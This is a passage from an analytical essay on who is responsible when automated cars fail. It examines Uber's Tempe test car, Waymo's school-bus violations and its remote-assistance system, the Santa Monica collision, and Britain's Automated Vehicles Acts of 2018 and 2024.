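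Her consent doesn't settle the whole matter. A different operator might leave his phone in his bag, circle the same loop for three hours, drift into a daydream and notice Herzberg one second before the impact. He would have accepted the same duty and neglected it with the same result, but most people would blame him far less, because nearly anyone's attention would eventually drift. Swimming pools rotate their lifeguards for this reason. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving, although it recommended one after two and a half. If an employer demands more attention than people can give, an employee's agreement doesn't make the demand reasonable.

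One party can also deserve more blame without another deserving less. Uber's managers rarely looked at the recordings, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. They retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The company thus had good evidence that its human safeguard was failing, but it kept a braking design that depended on that safeguard. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, told the court that with only one employee in the car a crash was a matter of time. This is a strong argument for blaming Uber and a weaker one for excusing her. The Tempe outcome was unfair mainly because the inquiry into individual guilt did not go beyond the operator. It is hard to judge whether the law offered any basis for going further, because Polk did not explain her decision about the company.

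Consent counts for less with private owners. McGee had no training course, no supervisor and no colleague in the next seat, and any consent he gave came from buying a car and dismissing its warnings. If the plaintiffs are right that the name and the advertising misled him, he accepted a duty that was harder than the seller had led him to believe. He is still to blame for looking for a phone on the floor at 62 mph, which would be reckless in any car. The law in most places still holds a driver using Level 2 assistance to the full duty of care, while a British statute gives immunity to the person in a car that doesn't need watching.

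It is fairer to require people to supervise a car, and to blame them for failing to, when whoever gives them that duty has made it possible to carry out. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made the operators' job more manageable. It put two people in each car so that the one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road, and it limited time in that seat to four hours per shift. Each operator signed the phone policy. If an operator looked away for several seconds, a camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe, and tested at no more than 25 mph. An operator who streamed a show under those conditions would have had very little excuse.

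## A driverless car that asks for advice: the school buses of Austin

In Tempe and Key Largo, the person at the wheel failed to watch the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. These Level 4 cars cannot rely on a human to take over, but their software can ask a person in an office about an unclear scene. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, one of these remote workers gave a car the wrong answer, and it drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

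### One word from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended from its left side. The street has no median, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A Waymo with no passengers was coming the other way, in daylight and on a dry road. The only official account so far is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

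The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent the company's remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo pulled away and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

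Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them had human drivers, so an ordinary driver would not obviously have done better than the Waymo. Four of the five did worse, because they never stopped for the bus, while the Waymo's software had at first correctly done so. The human drivers' conduct doesn't excuse the Waymo, because the law applied to each vehicle separately. The passing cars were evidence that drivers were ignoring the bus's signals, not that the signals were off. The Waymo was also already stopped with nobody aboard, so it would have lost almost nothing by waiting. The driver behind it may have taken its departure as a sign that it was safe to go, though the NTSB does not suggest this.

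The car in Austin acted correctly until a human gave it false information, unlike the car in Tempe, which made a mistake that the human failed to correct.

### Advice from a human to a machine

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. In remote driving, a person at a screen steers and brakes, so even a short video delay is dangerous.

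In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned seven companies about remote assistance, and their letters in reply are the fullest public description of how companies use it. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's specialists advise its driverless trucks much as a dispatcher advises a human driver, but cannot steer or brake them. May Mobility's agents can approve a maneuver that the vehicle's software proposes. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take control of a car that is at or near a standstill and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it replied.

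Waymo's letter describes the usual steps. When the software meets an ambiguous scene, it sends a request, sometimes even if it could proceed without help. An agent with the right certification receives the request, while the car keeps control and keeps working on the problem. Most of the time, the software resolves the question before the agent replies. If advice arrives, the software can use or reject it, and the agent returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. The exchange takes seconds. In one case that Waymo filmed, the car held off taking a path an agent had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it.

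Drivers usually get advice from a navigation device or a warning chime, then decide for themselves what to do. Here a person gives the advice and the software decides what to do with it.

The arrangement avoids one difficulty Bainbridge described, because nobody has to stare at a screen for hours waiting for a rare failure. But it worsens the other, the lack of time to understand the situation, because a remote agent has only seconds to make sense of a street they have never seen.

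The car's ability to reject advice is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The car requests advice when its software is uncertain, so the software is poorly equipped to recognize a wrong answer. Waymo says it designed the system to refuse unsafe paths, and a system can do that by checking for obstacles. But the lane beside a stopped school bus may be clear, and drivers still have to stop because a child could step into it.

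An example with invented numbers shows how much doubt a single "No" leaves. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70 percent, and agents answer correctly 98 times in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.7 × 0.02) ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98),

or about 4.5 percent. That would be low enough for a question about a plastic bag in the road. For a bus that children are boarding, a 1-in-22 chance of driving past active signals is high, and the alternative is a short wait. If a second agent answered "No" independently, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,000. A company could therefore let one "Yes" keep the car in place but require two people to release it.

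The agent is easy to blame because the mistake was a single, visible word. Waymo's policy is to withdraw an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and require retraining. That is sensible quality control, but if the inquiry stopped there, the agent could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Waymo wrote the procedure, chose what the agent could see and let one answer send the car past the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

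### What Markey's office learned

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests was not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them unaided. That is a fair point about the raw number, but Markey had also asked how often a human's input changes what the car does, and Waymo withheld that too. Without this figure and the share of the remote staff's answers that are wrong, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the driving depends on people.

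Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is far too few to drive the cars, but evidently enough to answer short questions. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines. They held Philippine driver's licenses and were trained in local American road rules. A specialized team in the United States handled collisions and dealings with the police. The typical one-way delay between a car and an agent was 150 milliseconds for American centers and 250 for those abroad. The United States had no federal standard for any of this.

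Markey's office rightly argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice, since the car acted on the agent's advice. The office also wonders whether the agent lacked an American license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Neither explanation fits well, because the agent was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. A poor camera angle, a hurried glance or a misread question would explain the mistake at least as well.

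Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, to investigate the industry's practices. He was also working on a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo points out that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited its program in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's best practice. But the audit came before the wrong answer in Austin, and the industry's best practice may not be good enough for school buses.

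### One fault in 3,067 cars

The January incident followed months of trouble with school buses, and most of that trouble did not involve remote agents. Waymo explained one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software had long kept its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and it deployed the update widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The software then put getting out of the way, which is normally good driving, ahead of stopping for children, and the car drove on past the flashing lights.

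Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars running the software had the defect. Human drivers have bad habits too, but the habits differ from driver to driver. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a driver has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of developing a habit of passing stopped school buses. Among 3,000 separate drivers, about three will develop it each year. If 3,000 cars run the same software, and the software has the same chance of developing the fault, the long-run average is also three cars a year, but all 3,000 develop it together in about one year out of 1,000 and none do in the other years.

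A good record is therefore weaker evidence about a fleet's future than about the future of 3,000 unconnected drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that if the violations were new in the fall of 2025, the earlier safe miles were evidence about different software. Waymo says this fault appeared only with the August release, so his argument applies here. The old miles are still useful evidence, because each release keeps much of what came before. But a small change to one part of the software can alter how the cars behave in a situation the engineers weren't thinking about.

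Shared software also makes repairs fast. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, a safety committee approved a correction on October 30, and every affected car had it by November 17, 12 days after the rollout began. Nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. Austin's schools do correct human drivers with cameras on the buses, and Koopman reports that only 2 percent of those caught offend again, but the cameras have to catch each driver first. However, the fault itself had reached the fleet through an update, so an update can also spread a new fault to every car within days.

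### The violations after the repair

By November 20, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymos passing its stopped buses since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. On December 1, two weeks after it finished updating the cars, Waymo received its 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

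Waymo filed the recall on December 10, formally declaring a safety defect. No car had to go to a workshop, because all of them already had the new software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault. Austin's schools alone had counted more violations than that, so the cars were probably passing buses for other reasons too.

The incident on East Oltorf Street supports this. The car stopped and moved only after the agent answered, which does not look like the fault Waymo had described. The November update may have worked as its engineers intended and still left another way for a car to commit the same violation. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January, at least four of them since the update.

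NHTSA opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, somewhat fewer than Waymo listed in the recall. The agency is investigating whether the recall fixed the problem and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

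If Waymo is right about the citations, the problem may well have shrunk a great deal, since those months include the end of one school year and the start of another. But they also include the summer vacation, and violations can go uncited. Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, while the reports from Atlanta, where schools had logged six cases by December 2025, depended on somebody noticing. Waymo's own records, which NHTSA can require it to hand over, would be better evidence than the cameras or the reports.

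### Should the safer driver do the driving?

When reporters asked about the buses, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record. That reply relies on the moral argument that driving endangers other people without their consent, so whoever can do it with the least harm should drive.

North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* turns this argument into a duty that holds under five conditions. The technology must greatly reduce the risk that a traveler imposes on others, and the possible harm must be severe. No alternative may be considerably more efficient or spread the risks much more fairly. Finally, using the technology must not burden the traveler too much. The article finds the duty most plausible for people who would be dangerous at the wheel, such as drunk drivers. It also raises the objection that people who leave their decisions to machines become less able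 to make their own. This objection has some force for someone who would otherwise drive, but much less for a taxi passenger, who would have left the driving to someone else anyway.

Whether the first condition holds depends on crash rates. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that, compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

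These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, while Waymo had about three. A count that small can vary considerably by chance. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine. Even nine would be a reduction of about 85 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The choice of benchmark matters more. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier study at 56.7 million miles, describes the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues took human crashes from police reports and human mileage from state records, then matched the benchmark to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's crashes came from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The researchers work for Waymo, which has a stake in the result and controls the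 mileage data it supplies.

Some evidence comes from other methods. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, summarizes a comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so modern brakes and warning systems do not fully explain its advantage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage, so it cannot show how often cars crash. Its results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues, who found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the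 newsletter Understanding AI also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

The evidence is strong enough to say that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on the streets where they operate. It is weaker for other conclusions. The average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver cannot assume that letting the car drive would cut their own risk by 95 percent. The record also combines the performance of the cars and their remote helpers across many software releases. It counts crashes, so it leaves out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

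Around school buses in particular, Waymo says that its cars do better than human drivers, while Koopman's rough estimate is that they do perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers do set a low standard. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that put illegal passings in the United States at about 39.3 million in a year, and Waymo mentions more than 10,000 a year in Austin alone. But a fair comparison between two dozen violations by a small fleet and 10,000 by a whole city's drivers would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo has said only that its cars handle thousands of encounters a week nationwide, not how many of those required them to stop.

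### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger and was driving north at 17 mph past a line of five cars in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road between that car and the SUV ahead of it. The Waymo braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb and reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb.

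Waymo says the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. In a statement quoted in Education Week (2026), Waymo calls the lower impact speed evidence of a "material safety benefit". The NTSB has not published an impact speed or endorsed the model.

The comparison is plausible, since software can brake sooner than a person can. But it assumes a human driver in the same spot at the same speed, so it leaves out the decision to drive at that speed past a line of cars outside a school. NHTSA is investigating that decision. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it noted that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby, and asked whether the car had shown appropriate caution.

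A rough calculation suggests that the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same point at 15 mph, the limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet before the crash site. Steady braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from at least 17 mph to at most 6 mph before the impact, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6², or 253. At 15 mph, the square is only 225. The calculation does not account for how the girl's timing would have changed, and it does not show that the car was speeding, since the limit where it hit her was 25 mph. In Michon's terms, the software may have been better than a human at the operational task of braking but have made a worse tactical decision about how fast to go.

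### Eight hours a day without Waymo

The safety argument also supports Waymo's refusal to stop operating during school hours. If the cars had stayed off the road, some of their passengers would have taken cars with human drivers, who crash more. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid one serious crash for about every 5 million miles they drive and one crash that sets off an airbag for about every 760,000 miles. They had driven about 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026. A pause of a few weeks during school hours would have removed far fewer than 5 million miles, so the expected number of extra serious crashes was probably well under one, though there might have been an extra airbag crash.

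But the fleet was illegally passing a stopped bus roughly once a week. Nobody has published the chance that such a pass hits a child, so we can't tell whether a pause would have prevented more harm than it caused. Waymo decided whether to pause on behalf of the families at the bus stops, who had not chosen to accept that uncertainty.

A reader of Koopman's article replied that cars that do worse in a few rare situations may be worth accepting if they save many lives overall. This is a good reason to prefer the whole fleet to no fleet, but narrower measures are also possible. Koopman mentions some, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the buses' online tracking data to keep the cars away from them. When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA, and kept its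 taxis running elsewhere.

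## A law that says who is responsible: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Prosecutors and a jury had to work out who was responsible after people died in Tempe and Key Largo. Britain's Parliament tried to settle the question in advance. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to answer for how an automated car drives, and it protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most of what the car does. Those provisions were not yet in force in late 2026. The supervised robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London that September run under older rules, which leave a human driver responsible.

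### As safe as a careful and competent driver

A government minister, the Secretary of State, can authorize a car as self-driving if it passes a test. The car must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings so they can step in immediately. A car with driver assistance therefore fails. The minister assesses each car for particular places and conditions, so a car can pass on motorways and fail in towns. According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a car must pass this test and meet the other requirements before legal responsibility for its behavior changes.

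The minister must also write a statement of safety principles, which needs Parliament's approval. The principles must be designed to make authorized cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such cars.

*Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, describes the first aim as notably above the standard the law expects of people. That is doubtful, because the Act also uses the careful and competent driver to measure what one can reasonably expect of a person who has just taken over from a car. But careful and competent driving is a higher standard than average driving, so a comparison with average drivers, like Waymo's, would not be enough to show that a car meets it.

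The two aims can conflict. Suppose average drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles and careful ones have 6. Automated cars that had 8 would make the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they would fail the first aim. Cars that had 6 would meet the first aim, but if they made travel so cheap that people rode 200 million miles instead of 100 million, serious crashes would rise from 10 to 12. The second aim therefore depends on how much people use the cars as well as on how safely the cars drive.

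### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, and a public register must show who it is. The entity will usually be a company, perhaps the carmaker or the software developer. It has general responsibility for making sure the car continues to pass the self-driving test. It must also have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job.

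Traffic law is written for human drivers, so Parliament needed a way to apply it to cars that drive themselves. Under the Act, a car commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offense, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Proving an infraction doesn't require showing what that hypothetical person was thinking.

After an infraction, the minister can order the company to reduce the chance of a repeat, compensate road users, or pay a penalty. Compensation can cover inconvenience and annoyance as well as injury, so a company might have to pay people delayed by a stalled car. Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may link it to the company's turnover. The minister can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorization.

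Besides these non-criminal measures, the Act creates criminal offenses for companies, mainly concerning information. A company that gives the minister false information relevant to safety, or withholds information it must provide, commits an offense unless it proves it took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consent to the offense commit it too, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. If the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum rises to 14 years.

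### The user-in-charge

Some authorized cars will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. This person sits in the car while its self-driving feature is on and is in a position to take control, but is not controlling it. The role roughly matches that of the person who must stay ready in a Level 3 car.

The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offenses caused by the way the car drives, such as speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving. The immunity also covers some consequences of the car's driving that appear only after the user takes over. If the car drifts into the wrong lane and the user takes the wheel there, the user commits no offense by being in that lane, as long as he or she then drives as well as expected of a careful and competent driver.

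In most other respects, the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so the user must be sober and hold a license. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chooses to walk away from the car. A user who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorized to loses the immunity. A user who climbs into the back seat keeps the legal duties of a user-in-charge until another person takes over or the feature is off.

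The user must also notice obvious danger before switching the feature on. Using the car is a crime if a careful user would have seen that it was in a dangerous state, for instance because a sensor was hanging off. If someone dies, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

Drunk people perhaps have the strongest reason to let a machine drive, but because a user-in-charge must be sober, they would need a car that can drive without one.

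### The transition demand

If a car with a user-in-charge reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway on which it is authorized to drive itself, it issues a transition demand for the user to take control within a set period.

The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but it does not specify a number of seconds. Anyone who might legally be in charge must be able to perceive the transition demand, so a chime alone would not be enough for a deaf user. Detailed rules are still to come. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence that closed in March 2026, included a section on transition demands.

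UN Regulation 157, an existing international rule, gives some idea of the likely length. It covers lane-keeping systems that do the driving on motorway-type roads, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains. If the driver does not respond to a demand, such a system normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop the car. At 70 mph, a car covers about 310 meters in that time. Ten seconds is more than enough time to take hold of the wheel, but working out what is happening on the road takes longer, especially for someone who has been reading.

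The car must continue to drive safely and legally throughout the transition period, so a company cannot use the demand to hand an emergency over to the user. If a child runs out two seconds after the demand begins, the car still has to avoid the child. Uber's test car, by contrast, delayed braking for a second in an emergency without telling the operator.

If the user ignores the demand, the car must give another alert when the period ends and then deal safely with the lack of a response. From that moment the user is no longer immune. Suppose a man sleeps through a demand and his car pulls onto the hard shoulder. If stopping there is an offense, he may be held responsible for it as the driver. But if the car hits traffic cones because its designers did not equip it to handle a sleeping user, he keeps his immunity, because the car has failed to meet a requirement for which the company is responsible.

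### Why carmakers have hesitated over Level 3

These rules help explain why carmakers have been slow to sell Level 3 cars. A company that sells one takes over responsibility for the driving and must build a car that can handle everything for at least the length of the warning. The customer can read or answer email, but often only in narrow conditions, and still has to stay awake, sober and in the driver's seat. The system that Mercedes-Benz began selling in Germany in 2022 worked only on motorways, and at first only up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams.

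Carmakers have an incentive to offer Level 2 systems rather than more automated ones, because the driver remains legally responsible for watching the car. The Act may strengthen this incentive, because a company becomes responsible for the driving only if the car is authorized, and it can choose not to apply for authorization.

The main counterweight is a restriction on advertising. From January 7, 2027, companies marketing to users in Britain may describe a vehicle as "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" or "automated" only if it is officially recognized as able to drive itself, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A company that wants to use those words must accept the responsibility that comes with that recognition. "Autopilot", the name at issue in the Key Largo trial, is not one of the restricted terms. But the Act separately makes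 it an offense to mislead people into thinking that an unapproved car can safely drive itself, and a prosecutor could try to apply that to the name. The size of the Key Largo verdict may also make Level 2 look like a greater legal risk to manufacturers than it once did.

### Cars with nobody in charge

For a car that needs no user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi, the Act adds a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a trip. Like the company responsible for the driving, it must be reputable, financially sound and competent. One company could fill both roles, or a software developer could be responsible for the driving while a taxi firm oversees the trips.

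It is a crime to send out a car with nobody able to control it unless the car has both an authorized feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

The remote agent's mistake in Austin shows how the two roles could cause disputes. The minister cannot penalize the company responsible for the driving if the operator's failure to meet its licensing duties "wholly caused" the infraction. Suppose a developer was responsible for the driving, a taxi firm was the operator, and the firm's agent wrongly told a car that a bus's signals were off. The developer would blame the agent. The taxi firm could reply that the agent's mistake was only part of the cause, because the developer had built a car that relied on a single answer. If that reply succeeded, the minister could still act against the developer. Waymo fills both roles in its own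 fleet, so it would have had no other company to blame.

### What was in force in late 2026

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but ministers are bringing it into force in stages. Since January 1, 2026, the existing offenses of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts have covered self-driving equipment and software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Since May 15, the authorities have been able to grant permits for automated passenger services, such as taxis and buses.

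The central provisions of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* are not yet in force. The official text, updated to June 12, 2026, marks all of Part 1 as "prospective", which covers authorization, the responsible company and the licensed operator. The minister cannot authorize any car until the safety principles take effect, and the government was consulting on a draft of them until September 9. Anthony Gold's article gives late 2027 as the planned date for the full set of regulations. Until cars are authorized, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity.

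Driverless taxis could arrive before then. The *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) allows companies to run cars without a safety driver, and Waymo hoped to carry passengers this way in London by the end of 2026. Such a pilot would run before the law required an authorized company to answer for the driving. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that the civil penalties for breaking the permit rules had not come into force with the rest of the scheme. The authorities would therefore depend heavily on their power to decide who gets a permit and on what conditions.

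### London's supervised robotaxis

Uber and Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, had licensed up to 15 cars for a one-year trial. The cars are electric Fords with added cameras and radar, according to *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026).

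The companies did not use the new permits. Their cars have the ordinary license for private hire vehicles (minicabs), so a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the trip (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Transport for London said no operator had yet begun the approval process for fully driverless cars (The Straits Times, *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*).

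On the first ride by a British journalist, the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open on a narrow street. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the safety driver took over for a few seconds. Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* reports that Wayve later said it was confident its system would have coped. Wayve may be right, but a driver who waits to find out whether the software will cope may have too little time to help if it doesn't. Early takeovers are therefore reasonable when a driver is supervising the car, even if some turn out to be unnecessary.

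These drivers have much the same task as Vasquez had in Tempe, and the 2024 Act would not relieve them of it even if it were fully in force. The Act's immunity applies only in an authorized car, whose driving nobody needs to monitor.

### Who pays: the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018

An older statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a British road or in another public place, the insurer must pay, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. People covered by the policy, such as the user-in-charge, can also claim for their own injuries. The insurer pays proportionately less if the victim was partly to blame. It can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, such as the manufacturer.

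Probably none of this applies to the London robotaxis. The 2018 Act counts a vehicle as driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. According to Anthony Gold's article, a safety driver would probably rule out the insurer's automatic liability in most cases, though this depends on the driver's duties and the car's operating mode, not just on whether someone is present. The London licenses require the driver to stay ready to intervene, which also suggests that the insurer would not be automatically liable.

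An injured person could argue that the driver is only a precaution and that the software does not need watching. Wayve's confidence about the van doors would help that argument a little. But under the first part of the 2018 Act, *Automated vehicles*, to count as an automated vehicle, a car must also be on the minister's official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. If it is not on the list, the insurer has no automatic liability, whatever the person behind the wheel was doing.

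The victim would then have to show that the driver was negligent or that the car was defective. Proving either may require sensor recordings and software logs that the companies hold. The presence of a safety driver, meant to protect the public, can therefore make it harder for an injured person to get compensation.

### One collision under three arrangements

An automated car in London turns left across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. Its software had detected her but wrongly predicted she would stop. An attentive person in the driver's seat would have had about three seconds to see the danger and brake. The first column of the table applies the rules for London's robotaxis in 2026, assuming the car is not on the official list. The other two apply the 2024 Act as it will work once fully in force.

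| | Safety driver | User-in-charge | Nobody in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be prosecuted for the turn | The safety driver | Nobody, if the immunity applies | Nobody |
| Who pays the cyclist | The motor insurer if the driver was negligent, or the manufacturer or developer if the car was defective | The car's insurer, whoever was at fault | The car's insurer, whoever was at fault |
| Who must fix the software | No company has this duty under the 2024 Act | The company responsible for the driving | The company responsible for the driving |

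The safety driver is in the weakest position, because a prosecutor could argue that a careful driver would have braked within the three seconds available. If the van doors had swung open only half a second before the impact, the driver would have had a good defense, but the cyclist would then have had to prove a defect in the car. In either case, Wayve would presumably correct the software, and Transport for London could reconsider the licenses.

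The user-in-charge may have committed no offense, even if they were reading a novel. But if the car had issued a transition demand and the time to respond had run out before the turn, the user could be prosecuted as a driver, unless the car had failed to deal safely with the lack of a response. Being drunk would also be an offense, even though it had no effect on the turn.

When nobody is in charge, a passenger is no more responsible than one in an ordinary taxi. The licensed operator may have to answer for how it oversaw the vehicle, for example if its staff saw the same error all week and did nothing.

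Once the Act is in force, the minister can order the responsible company to prevent similar turns and fine it if it doesn't. Government inspectors can separately investigate the cause without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States. The company or its managers face prison or a criminal fine under the Act only if they broke another of its rules, for instance by hiding test results that showed the software misjudging cyclists.

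### California and Texas

American states have simpler ways to handle a traffic violation when there is no driver to ticket. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls its permits. The notice itself carries no fine, but it gives the department a record of violations, whereas a British compliance notice orders a company to address them. A dozen Californian notices about the same maneuver could still lead the department to restrict a fleet, which would cost the company far more than a dozen tickets.

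Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only for deciding whether the vehicle obeyed traffic laws. This works well for a company like Waymo, which runs its own system in its own fleet, but less well for private cars. If a family buys a car along with its driving system, the family could count as the operator when the car runs a red light, though they cannot inspect or change the software. The British Act avoids this by placing responsibility on the company named in the authorization, whoever owns the car. Neither American rule determines who compensates an injured cyclist, which still depends on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

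### Does naming a company close the responsibility gap?

One answer is that the British Act closes the responsibility gap by giving somebody the duty to know how a learning machine behaves and to control it. The responsible company accepts its role before anything goes wrong, and the minister can require it to collect and share information about how its cars drive. If the company then says it could not have predicted the turn into the cycle lane, one can ask what it tested and what its other cars had been doing, because not knowing can itself be a failure. People often take on responsibility this way. For example, a teacher who leads a school trip is responsible for the children's safety without knowing in advance which child will wander off.

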